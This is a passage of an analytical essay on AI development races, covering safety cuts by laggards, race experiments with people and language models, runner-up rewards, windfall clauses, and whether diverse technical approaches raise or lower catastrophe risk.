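The argument works when the laggard is one or two months behind but fails at four or five months. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that actors who learn they are far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. An unusual approach gives such a team a reason to continue, because it offers a small chance of winning a race the team would otherwise lose. Since that chance is small, the team has little to lose by making its system less safe. In this example, the laggard both takes the unusual approach and cuts safety once it is more than about 3.7 months behind.

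Timing weakens the argument further. A team usually chooses its approach long before it decides how much testing to do. By the time it has a working system, it may know roughly when the leader will finish, and a fully hostile laggard will drop the test whenever the month saved would turn a loss into a win. If the laggard started one month behind, the unusual approach still reduces the chance of this from 33% to 8%. If it started three months behind, the unusual approach now raises the chance from zero to 8%.

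The example also assumes that the unusual approach is as quick on average as the familiar one. If it takes more than 0.8 months longer, a laggard one month behind goes back to the familiar approach and drops the test. A laggard two months behind would accept a longer delay, as Cabral's laggard accepts a less promising path. But if the delay exceeds about 1.7 months, this laggard drops the test even on the unusual approach. An alternative has to be nearly as good as the familiar approach to prevent a safety cut, and many speculative ideas will not be that good.

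### An unfamiliar system and a leader that responds

Full testing may also be less effective on an unfamiliar system. Engineers may have designed their tests around how the familiar approach fails, so the tests miss new kinds of failure. Suppose a fully tested system built with the unusual approach works only 80% of the time. A laggard two months behind would still choose that approach, because it would be much more likely to win. Its chance of causing a disaster would be 6.7%, compared with 5% if it had used the familiar approach and dropped the test. An unusual approach is a safe substitute for a safety cut only if the team can tell whether the resulting system is dangerous.

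The leader may copy the unusual approach. If it can do so immediately and keep its head start, the two teams have the same luck again, and a laggard one month behind returns to cutting safety. A laggard that expects to be copied has less reason to try anything new.

Cabral's model probably overstates how easy copying would be in an AI race, because in the model a firm keeps its whole lead when it changes paths. A laboratory that abandoned large language models for a simulation of an animal brain could not take all its data, software and engineering experience with it. An unusual approach is more likely to relieve the pressure to cut safety when it requires specialised knowledge or equipment, or when the laggard can hide it. An algorithm that an engineer can describe in one conversation is much less protected against copying.

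Even a leader that does not copy may become less careful. Suppose it is three months ahead and its rival uses the familiar approach. The rival cannot finish until 1.5 months after the leader's planned date, so the leader can spend that time on extra testing without risking its victory. If the rival switches to the unusual approach, it may finish up to three months before the leader. The leader then has a 25% chance of losing, and each extra month of testing would lower its chance of winning by about eight percentage points. In the table, a laggard three months behind causes no disasters with either approach, but if it chooses the unusual one, the leader can no longer add testing without risking its victory.

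### What happens when people fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, offers some evidence about how people behave when they are behind. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

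The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. But a player who had chosen Unsafe and then won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

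The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions.

In the fullest version of that analysis, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 57% of the time. The result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and being further ahead was associated with more Unsafe choices.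 The title therefore states the finding more strongly than the data support.

The rival's last move was a more reliable predictor. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 83% higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. This suggests that players often matched their rivals. Neither figure establishes a cause, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

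The rules also make the effect of falling behind harder to interpret. Setbacks affected only winners and tied players, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units a round without fearing one. Some trailing players may therefore have chosen Unsafe for the extra money, without expecting to catch up. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment tested willingness to take a private risk, whereas in the race models a disaster harms everyone.

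### The same race with language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game and extended it to groups of three to five players. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models chose Unsafe in the larger groups when the prompt gave them no personality. A leader was in first place or tied for it, and a trailer was the only player in last place.

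| Model | Leaders | Players in the middle | Trailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano followed the expected pattern, while position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. But when the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and trailers 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because players that often choose Unsafe move faster, so those already inclined to choose it are more likely to become leaders.

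The same problem affects the human data. Pham and colleagues report that human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Choosing Unsafe helped them get ahead, so the difference does not show that being ahead makes people reckless.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the game only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The larger models in the study may have done better, but a plausible series of moves does not prove that a model was reasoning about its position. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested.

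### An experiment with a choice of approach

Neither experiment lets players choose an approach, so neither tests whether players would take an unusual approach instead of cutting safety. A new version could let half the pairs choose between a steady approach and an unusual one, and give the other pairs only the steady one. The steady approach would always advance a player one step a round. The unusual one would advance them two steps or none, with equal probability, so it would also average one step. Players would separately choose Safe or Unsafe, with Unsafe adding half a step to either approach.

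Researchers could assign head starts at random, which would separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the habits that put a player behind. They would also need to remove the extra payment for Unsafe moves and have both players lose their earnings in a disaster, whoever caused it.

If the relief argument is right, trailing players should choose Unsafe less often when they can take the unusual approach. The worked example predicts that players who start slightly behind will choose Unsafe less often, while those who start far behind will choose it more often. An average over all laggards could hide both effects. Researchers should therefore compare players with the same head start or deficit, and record how often they combine the unusual approach with Unsafe development.

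In another group, the leader could see and copy the laggard's approach, so that both players get the same luck. If copying removes the relief, laggards in this group should choose Unsafe more often than those whose approach stays private. The experiment should also record whether leaders choose Unsafe more often once their rivals have an unusual approach, because safer choices by laggards could otherwise hide riskier choices by leaders.

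## How much depends on the winner taking everything

A developer that has fallen behind gambles on an unusual approach, or skips a test, because finishing second is worth little. Most of the race models so far assume that second place is worth nothing.

People who call the AI race winner-take-all may mean that the first developer will earn all the profit, or that it will gain lasting power over everyone else. Either claim can be true without the other. A developer might share its market with five rivals and still use a few months' lead to gain a military advantage that nobody can reverse. Another might earn all the profit for a year and then lose its customers to a better product. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner made the claim about power in 2024, arguing that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind".

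How much a team cuts safety depends more on what it believes second place is worth than on what second place is actually worth, because it doesn't know the actual value when it decides how long to test. A team that wrongly expects to get nothing for coming second will hurry as much as a team that really would get nothing.

### Who gets the rest of the prize

In the basic race model, enmity measures how much worse it is to lose to a rival than to win, so a smaller gap between the payoffs for first and second place works like lower enmity. If neither of two teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and *μ* = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.5 to 1.

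Rewarding the runner-up can also change which approach the teams choose. In the earlier example, approach A works half the time, approach B works with probability *b*, and two successful teams expect half the prize each. Suppose the first to finish still earns 1, but a runner-up with a working system now earns 0.6, so that each expects 0.8 when both succeed. If both teams are on A, one will now switch to B only if *b* exceeds 0.44, compared with 0.33 before. (If each successful team expects a share *v*, the threshold is *v*/(1 + *v*).) Teams are more likely to follow the same approach because sharing it with a rival now reduces their expected prize by less.

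This is a worked extension, but it agrees with Letina's finding that fiercer competition among a fixed number of firms produces more variety and less duplication. Softening the prize in this way weakens competition, so it has the opposite effect. It requires a market in which two successful teams together earn 1.6 times as much as one would alone, perhaps because they serve different customers.

Other ways of softening the prize affect the choice of approach differently. The three softer schemes in the table all leave a gap of 0.4 between first and second place. The safety levels are for the case where both teams have a system to deploy, neither knows any team's capability, and *μ* = 1.

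| Reward scheme | First to finish | Runner-up with a working system | Team whose approach failed | Safety level | Value of *b* above which a team leaves A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Runner-up earns extra | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Winner gives part of the prize to a successful runner-up | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Winner gives part of the prize to its rival in any case | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

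If the winner shares only with a runner-up that also succeeds, a team that succeeds alone keeps everything and two successful teams still expect half the prize each, so the threshold stays at 0.33. If the winner gives its rival a share whether or not the rival succeeds, the threshold falls to 0.22. A team that tries B and fails then still gets something when its rival succeeds on A, so it loses less by choosing a different approach. Making the prize less winner-take-all therefore leads teams to choose more similar approaches only when the extra reward depends on a team's own success.

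Rewarding the runner-up can make a race less safe if it leads the teams to choose the same approach. At *b* = 0.4, two teams can settle on different approaches under winner-take-all, but both choose A if the runner-up earns 0.6. Sharing an approach reduces *w*, the range of luck that affects each team separately. With separate approaches and *w* = 1, the winner-take-all race has a safety level of 0.5. With a shared approach and the runner-up earning 0.6, the level is 1.25*w*. This is less safe than the winner-take-all race if *w* falls below 0.4, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.84 between the teams' capabilities. If the teams would share an approach anyway, rewarding the runner-up this way makes them safer.

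### Market sharing and the kind of research firms choose

Economists' conclusions about technical risk also depend on the winner-take-all assumption. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, studied a patent race in which only the first firm earns anything. They found that when early and late discoveries are equally likely, competing firms never take less technical risk than is best for society, and may take more. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, let firms share the market after their research and reached the opposite conclusion, that competition produces too little technical risk.

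Cabral explains the result by "business stealing", meaning that part of what a successful firm earns comes from its rivals' sales. Extending the earlier example shows how sharing a market can discourage a gamble. One firm's product has a quality between 4 and 5, and its rival can choose the same range or a range from 3 to 6. The rival preferred the wider range when the winner earned the full quality of its product. If the two firms instead divide a market of fixed size in proportion to quality, the wider range lowers the rival's average share from 50% to 49.6%, because a very good product wins fewer extra customers than a very bad one loses. Society would still gain from the gamble, because the better of the two products would improve on average.

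Sharing the market doesn't remove the other distortion, however. Bulut and Moschini (2005), in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments*, note that firms in Cabral's model still choose projects that are too similar. If AI developers expect to share the market, they may therefore choose research that is both conventional and alike. Each tendency would leave less independent luck in the race and so make it closer, which would offset some of the benefit of a softer prize. (This is an inference, since neither model includes a hazard.)

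Bulut and Moschini ask what happens when firms can protect a discovery with either a patent or secrecy. In their model, two firms decide how far to depart from each other's research, and a larger departure lowers a firm's own chance of success. A firm that succeeds alone can choose whichever protection is worth more. When both succeed, a firm that relies on secrecy risks being shut out by the other's patent. Under a wide range of conditions, both firms then patent, and each has an even chance of getting priority.

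Being able to keep an invention secret raises the reward for succeeding alone, but not for succeeding together. In one example, a 20-year patent gives its holder 55% of an invention's value to society. If patents are the only protection, the firms' results have a correlation of 0.76. If firms can also choose secrecy and secrets never leak, the correlation falls to 0.63, which is closer to the social optimum of 0.48.

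In this model, the extra reward goes only to a firm whose rival fails. The reward gives a firm a reason to try a different approach from its rival's, without increasing what it gains by narrowly beating a rival that also succeeds. A real laboratory has more trouble telling these cases apart, because when it finishes, it may not know whether its rival is a month from success or will never succeed.

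### Payment along the way

A race can also be less than winner-take-all because teams earn money before the end. In *To regulate or not*, teams compete for a benefit in each round as well as for a final prize. An unsafe team moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its own earnings. Teams tend to copy strategies that have earned well, and some become unsafe after a rival makes an unsafe move.

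The length of the race determines whether the final prize or the benefit from each round matters more. In the main example, each round is worth 4 and the final prize 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the final prize is worth 100 a round, and unsafe teams take over even when constant unsafe development carries a 60% chance of a setback. If the race lasts a million rounds, the final prize is worth 0.01 a round. Speed then mainly brings a larger share of each round's benefit, and safe strategies do better at the same level of risk.

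In short races, the model has two thresholds for the chance of a setback, and both depend on *s*, how many times faster an unsafe team moves than a safe one. Two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe teams but reach it *s* times sooner, so they are worse off on average than two safe teams only if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Safe behaviour spreads only if the chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 comes from the winner-take-all prize. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total.

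If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all the teams were safe, but unsafe development spreads. In an extension of the model, giving the runner-up a quarter of the final prize lowers the upper threshold from 78% to 53%. Giving it 40% closes the gap between the thresholds, provided that the runner-up receives its share when the winner finishes and keeps it if the winner has a setback. The prize can therefore remain quite unequal without creating this conflict.

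*To regulate or not* also recommends encouraging risk-taking when the chance of a setback is below the lower threshold. The main results do not change when competitors share the harm from a setback. But the advice is hard to apply when the harm could also reach people who had no part in the race and no share of the prize, as it could in a serious AI accident.

### A promise to share the winnings

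Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits they later make. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to the 2013 race model. The winner donates a fraction *τ* of the prize, and every firm places some value on the causes that receive it, whichever firm wins. "Donation enmity" measures how much a firm dislikes those causes, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

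A pledge reduces the effective enmity between firms from *e* to

*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*),

where *d* is donation enmity. If fully hostile firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With *d* = 0.4 it falls only to 0.625, and two uninformed teams at *μ* = 1 would reach a safety level of 0.8.

Firms may want to sign because they gain more from a safer race than they lose in donations. Suppose each firm knows every firm's capability and the leader has a safety level of 0.5. With *d* = 0.4, pledging 62.5% of the prize is just enough to make the race completely safe. This pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75.

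The case for signing is usually stronger when the race is more dangerous, because firms facing near-certain disaster have little to lose by giving up the prize. With two firms, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, firms that don't yet know their capabilities would agree to pledge the whole prize only if donation enmity were about 0.4 or lower. By the model's formula, the limit is 0.83 for two fully hostile firms at *μ* = 1.

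A windfall clause could also encourage variety, because a firm that fails still benefits from the donations when its rival wins. In the two-approach example, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers from 0.33 to 0.2 the value of *b* at which a team leaves approach A. This extension assumes that each team cares about its rival's success as it does in the race model.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, and the firms have to trust the winner to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* acknowledges that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The clause is therefore better suited to a race for profits than to a race for power. If the winner can dominate everyone else, the runner-up has little reason to rely on its promise, and the clause won't reduce the pressure to win.

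### Whether the prize makes an AI race a prisoner's dilemma

The argument for a winner-take-all AI race rests mostly on what the technology might do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes influence over standards, access to new markets, and strategic and military advantages as plausible rewards for being first. It then studies how two countries would respond to them.

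Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive *A*. The other receives *B*, for the benefits of adopting the technology later. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*, below one half.

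If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating is worthwhile when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is also stable, and the countries face a coordination problem. Mutual acceleration remains stable because a country whose rival has accelerated incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too, and accelerating improves its chance of being first.

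The size of the prize matters only through *A* − *B*, the gap between first and second place. Suppose *A* is 10, *c* is 1 and *x* is 0.2. If *B* is 2, the left side is 2.4, which exceeds the cost *c*, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *B* is 8, the left side is 0.6 and restraint can last. A variety of approaches could have a similar effect by reducing the advantage of haste. If *B* is 2 but *x* rises to 0.4, the left side is 0.8, which is also below the cost. The figures and the link to approaches are an illustrative extension of the model. Similar approaches and an unequal prize multiply each other's effects, so reducing either one weakens the effect of the other.

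Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds with returns along the way. The less likely AGI is to arrive in any given round, the more those returns matter relative to the final prize. In *To regulate or not*, too, the prize matters less when the finish is more distant. With the figures from the dilemma above and a 50% chance of AGI each round, a country would accelerate unless restraint returned at least 1.4 more per round than acceleration before AGI arrived. With a 10% chance, the difference would need to be only about 0.16. Countries that respond to each other's past choices can sustain restraint more easily when the wait is long, as long as mutual restraint brings higher returns during the wait than mutual acceleration.

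*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, disputes the usual description of the race but accepts that the first system will win outright. It responds partly to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," and argued that deterrence between rivals could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50%.

In the essay's model, each side either builds a superintelligent system or pauses. If both pause, nothing changes. If one builds, the result is victory with probability 1 − *q* and doom for everyone with probability *q*. Building while the other side pauses is a bad bet once *q* exceeds

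*W*/(*W* + *D*),

where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to build if it expects the other to build.

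This threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, whereas the gap between first and second place is central to the RAND model. This is because AGI still arrives in the RAND model when both countries are careful, and each has an even chance of losing, while in the essay's model no one loses as long as both sides pause. The RAND model is therefore a better guide to whether developers will cut safety when all of them will keep developing AI, and the essay's model is a better guide to an agreement to stop.

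A harsh defeat still makes an agreement to stop more fragile. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and *q* is 12%, just above the threshold. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that the other will. If losing is neither good nor bad, 69% is enough. This example is an extension of the essay; according to the essay itself, the difficulty lies in verification and assurance.

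Much also depends on how people value the outcomes. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a decision-maker might hope to escape ageing and death through the technology, which would make winning more attractive. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the threshold would rise to 50%. The essay's author replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, are not taking life extension into account. The result also depends on the assumption that only the winner's system matters. The author told another commenter that if a misaligned system could cause doom even after losing the race, and the risk was high enough, pausing could be the better choice whatever the other side did.

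None of this shows that second place in AI is worthless. Abraham and colleagues note that laggards may benefit from the leader's work, and that this benefit could outweigh the advantage of being first. They also cite evidence that the United States may concentrate on developing the most advanced models and China on adopting them widely. Raman and colleagues found crowded competition among leading AI developers, which is hard to reconcile with one leader taking every customer. But usage data do not show who earns the profit, and one developer could still gain a decisive lead later.

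### What losing a race costs in structural biology

Scientists often describe their races as winner-take-all. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what the loser gets in one field, among biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these biologists to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months, until publication. This let Hill and Stein identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had each finished the same or a very similar protein before seeing the other's result.

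The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner over five years, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. It was 20% less likely to appear in a leading journal, but only about 3% less likely to be published at all. Most of the citation gap arose because the losing paper appeared in a less prominent journal. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the loser received only about 4% fewer citations.

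Losing also affected careers. Over the next five years, scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their work (34% fewer for newcomers and 16% fewer for veterans). They were slightly more likely to leave the field, though they did not publish significantly fewer papers. A single defeat can thus hurt a young scientist more than the figures for one paper suggest. A start-up that needs its next round of investment may be in a similar position.

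Being first did not even guarantee the larger share of credit. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. If AI customers behave in the same way, an established company could finish second and keep most of its market, while a newcomer would need more than a narrow lead.

Teams that were scooped before finishing also had ways to recover. They took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after depositing their results, and they more often broadened their papers, studied what the protein does, or used the winner's structure to help solve their own. They still received 28% fewer citations than the winners. Because these teams chose to continue, the figure may understate how much teams lose when they give up.

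Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect if they had just finished a very promising project. The table compares their answers with the records, including those of races chosen to resemble the survey's scenario.

| Outcome | All projects or races studied | Races most like the survey's | Scientists' average expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
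| Chance that a scooped project is published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

The scientists greatly overestimated both how likely they were to be scooped and how much they would lose if they were. Only 9% of those invited answered, and people who worry about being scooped may have been more willing to reply. Respondents may also have counted partial overlaps that Hill and Stein's definition excludes. But these problems probably don't explain the whole difference between the 59% loss they expected and the actual loss of 14% to 21%.

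A worked extension shows how much such a mistake could matter in an AI race. Suppose two teams know neither team's capability, and their independent luck has a range of *w* = 0.5. The runner-up actually loses 21% of the prize, so enmity is 0.21, and teams that know this take every precaution. If they instead believe the runner-up loses 59%, their safety level falls to 0.42 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 58%.

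Hill and Stein suggest that better information about the outcomes of races could ease scientists' fears. AI developers could similarly learn how many sales they lose by releasing late. No comparable record exists for the claim about lasting power, because no one has yet won that race. Citations are also a poor guide to military or political dominance, which a runner-up may not be able to share.

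## When some approaches are more dangerous than others

A better reward for second place can persuade teams to test their systems fully, but a fully tested system may still be dangerous. Some approaches may be more hazardous than others, however careful the team. For instance, software that learns by trial and error might be harder to control than software that follows rules its engineers wrote. If so, the mix of approaches in a race directly affects the danger.

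### The argument that similarity is safer

Some people who follow AI safety consider it lucky that the leading laboratories build their systems in much the same way. They argue, mainly in informal online discussions, that this similarity reduces the number of separate ways for things to go wrong and lets safety researchers concentrate on one kind of system.

Suppose each kind of system has a 10% chance of being disastrous, and that systems of the same kind are either all disastrous or all safe. If four laboratories build the same kind, the risk of disaster is 10%. If they build four different kinds with independent risks, the chance that all four are safe is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the risk of disaster is about 34%.

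On this view, a laboratory with an unusual design can add more danger than a better-funded one that copies the others. Secrecy can also add danger, because laboratories that can't read one another's research may choose different designs.

The sum exaggerates the difference if some dangers come from the laboratory rather than the approach. Two teams can follow the same method and still make different mistakes, such as a bug in one team's training code. To extend the example, suppose half of the 10% risk comes from flaws in the approach and half from each laboratory's independent mistakes. Four systems of the same kind then carry a risk of 23%, compared with 34% for four different kinds. Different approaches can also share a flaw. If the main danger is that developers reward their systems for the wrong behaviour, changing the design of the network may not help, and the risks of four different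 kinds could be nearly as correlated as those of four systems of the same kind.

The calculation also assumes that each system's hazard stays at 10% whatever the others do. But a close race on a shared approach gives teams more reason to cut back on safety. If that pressure raised the hazard of the shared approach above 34%, similarity would lose its advantage even if the argument's other assumptions held.

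### Whether the world uses every system

The 34% figure applies only if all four laboratories finish and the world uses all four systems. If the race ends with the first system, as in the 2013 race model, only one system can cause a disaster. Its hazard is 10% whether or not the other three teams were following the same approach. The table covers the cases in between.

| Systems in use | Risk that at least one is dangerous, same kind | Risk that at least one is dangerous, different kinds | Chance that none is sound, different kinds |
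|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% | 0.01% |

The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes futures in which one AI controls everything from futures in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time. It adds that most discussion of AI, at least until recently, assumed a single dominant AI. The argument for similarity depends on many AIs coexisting, or at least on the others having enough time to do harm before one takes control.

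But if several systems coexist, sound ones might stop a dangerous one. This is why variety does better in the last column of the table. The chance that none of the four systems is sound is 10% when they are all of the same kind, and 0.01% when their kinds differ.

To see how much protection variety would need, suppose a mixture of sound and dangerous systems leads to disaster with probability *q*, while a world with only dangerous systems always ends in disaster. Four different kinds are then safer than one if *q* is below about 29%. In other words, the sound systems have to prevent disaster at least 71% of the time. (This is a worked extension.)

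Whether sound systems could protect against dangerous ones depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. Engineered diseases, for example, may be much easier to release than to contain, and a sound system that arrives three months before a dangerous one might not have time to build defences. Someone who expects attackers to have this advantage will want developers to take as few separate risks as possible.

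The opposing view is that one trustworthy system could reduce the danger for everyone. Its developers could use it to find flaws in other systems, or publish a method for making those systems safe. If two systems that people couldn't control alone came into conflict, people could side with the trustworthy one. Systems with unrelated designs might also check one another's work better than copies of the same design, which may miss the same mistake. These benefits seem more plausible while people can still correct AI systems than after a system can cause a catastrophe within days.

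### A flaw with no alternative

Having several approaches can help before anyone uses a system, because developers who discover a flaw in one may be able to switch to another. Suppose safety tests catch 80% of dangerous approaches and never reject safe ones. If the field has only one approach, and it has a 10% chance of being dangerous, developers who obey the tests have an 8% chance of being left with no system and a 2% chance of using a dangerous one.

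Developers who had spent money for years and had nothing else to sell might release the rejected system anyway, which would return the risk to 10%. With four independent approaches, at least one would almost always pass. The risk would be 2.2% if the world used only one of the approaches that passed, and 7.8% if it used all of them. In this worked extension, variety is safer if developers would ignore the tests when they had no alternative, and similarity is slightly safer if they would obey the tests regardless.

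An alternative approach helps only if someone has kept it nearly ready to use. A laboratory that abandoned large language models after discovering a basic flaw couldn't replace them with an idea that only a few graduate students had worked on, with little computing power. It would need a second approach that already had enough money, equipment and experienced staff to take over, and private competitors have little reason to fund one.

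The field may also settle on the wrong approach before anyone has properly compared the alternatives. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of peptic ulcers. Early studies pointed to excess stomach acid as the cause, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on a bacterial cause nearly stopped, but a few dissenters kept pursuing the idea until decisive evidence for it appeared in 1984. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that closely connected researchers who share the same methods are especially likely to stop searching too soon because of early results. Researchers with different assumptions keep investigating several hypotheses for longer.

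Singer and Garzino Demo argue for diverse teams of AI agents in scientific discovery and don't consider whether one approach is more hazardous than another. But AI safety could also suffer if laboratories settle on one approach too early. A few reassuring tests might persuade every laboratory to adopt an approach whose worst failures appear only in more capable systems, while research on a safer alternative runs out of money.

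The value of having several approaches then depends on how people use them. As a worked extension, suppose each of four approaches has an unknown hazard, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. If the world uses all four, the risk of disaster is 34%. If it uses only the first to arrive, and speed is unrelated to safety, the risk is 10%. If researchers can measure the hazards first and everyone uses only the safest approach, the average risk falls to 4%. This last case requires reliable measurements and a way to stop the teams behind the other three approaches, both of which are hard to arrange in a race.

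A related argument for plurality concerns the number of projects. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) ask whether Western countries should merge their efforts to develop AGI. They call the answer very unclear, but tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This is a reason to have several projects, but it doesn't show that they should build different kinds of system, because several projects using the same approach would also keep power from concentrating in one.

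### Which approach arrives first

If the world uses only the first system, the hazard depends on which approach tends to finish first. A faster approach may also be more dangerous, for example if it skips the slow work of making a system understandable. Suppose a careful approach takes ten years on average and has a 5% hazard, while a fast one takes five years on average and has a 30% hazard. Assume both arrival times follow an exponential distribution, so that each approach's chance of succeeding stays constant from year to year until it succeeds.

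The fast approach has a 20% rate of success per year and the careful one a 10% rate, so the fast one wins two times in three. The expected hazard of the first system is

(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 5%) ≈ 22%.

The hazard is 5% in a field with only the careful approach, 30% in a field with only the fast one, and 22% in a field with both. Adding a second approach therefore makes the field more dangerous if it started with the careful approach and safer if it started with the fast one.

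The expected hazard is an average of the approaches' hazards, weighted by their rates of success. A new approach lowers the average if its own hazard is below the current average, and a faster approach moves the average further. For example, a third approach that takes ten years on average to succeed and has a 20% hazard would lower the average from 21.7% to 21.3%, even though it is four times as hazardous as the careful approach.

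The next table shows how changing the speed of either approach affects both the hazard and the average wait. (The figures are a worked extension.)

| Approaches in the race | Average wait for the first system | Expected hazard of the first system |
|---|---|---|
| Careful only | 10 years | 5% |
| Fast only | 5 years | 30% |
| Both | 3.3 years | 22% |
| Both, with the careful one twice as fast | 2.5 years | 17.5% |
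| Both, with the fast one half as fast | 5 years | 17.5% |

Speeding up the careful approach reduces the hazard as much as slowing down the fast one, but the first system then arrives after an average of 2.5 years instead of five. Someone who thinks society needs more time to prepare would prefer to slow the fast approach. A government that can't influence the teams using the fast approach, perhaps because they are abroad, may only be able to support the careful one.

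The careful approach helps only if its success prevents the fast one from being used later. If the world eventually uses both systems and their hazards are independent, the risk is 33.5%, which is higher than the risk from the fast one alone. A team that wins with a careful approach would have to satisfy the demand for the technology, persuade its rivals to stop, or protect people from the rivals' systems.

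Exponential arrival times also give the slower approach a better chance of winning than more predictable ones would, because it could succeed in its first year. If each approach instead needs four breakthroughs in turn, with the same average total times, the careful approach wins only 17% of the time and the expected hazard rises to 26%. If each approach took exactly its average time, the fast one would always win, and adding the careful one would change nothing. A safer alternative therefore reduces the hazard most when progress is unpredictable or the alternative isn't much slower.

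### How teams choose between a safer approach and a faster one

The hazard of an approach also affects which approach teams choose. In another worked extension, each team is fully hostile, so it cares only about winning with a system that works. The averages and hazards are the same as above, but the teams' finishing dates are independent even when they follow the same approach.

If two teams both choose the careful approach, each has a 47.5% chance of winning with a working system. A team that switched to the fast approach would win the race more often, but that chance would fall to 46.7%, so neither team has a reason to switch. If both start on the fast approach, each has a 35% chance, and switching to the careful one would lower it to 31.7%. Two teams can therefore settle on either approach, and the risk of disaster is 5% if both use the careful one and 30% if both use the fast one.

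Adding a third team removes the safer outcome. If all three use the careful approach, each succeeds 31.7% of the time, but a team that switches to the fast approach while the others stay careful succeeds 35% of the time. At these figures, each team does better with the fast approach whatever the other two choose, so all three choose it and the risk is 30%. They may still test their systems as thoroughly as that approach allows, in which case a regulator who looked only for missing tests would find nothing wrong.

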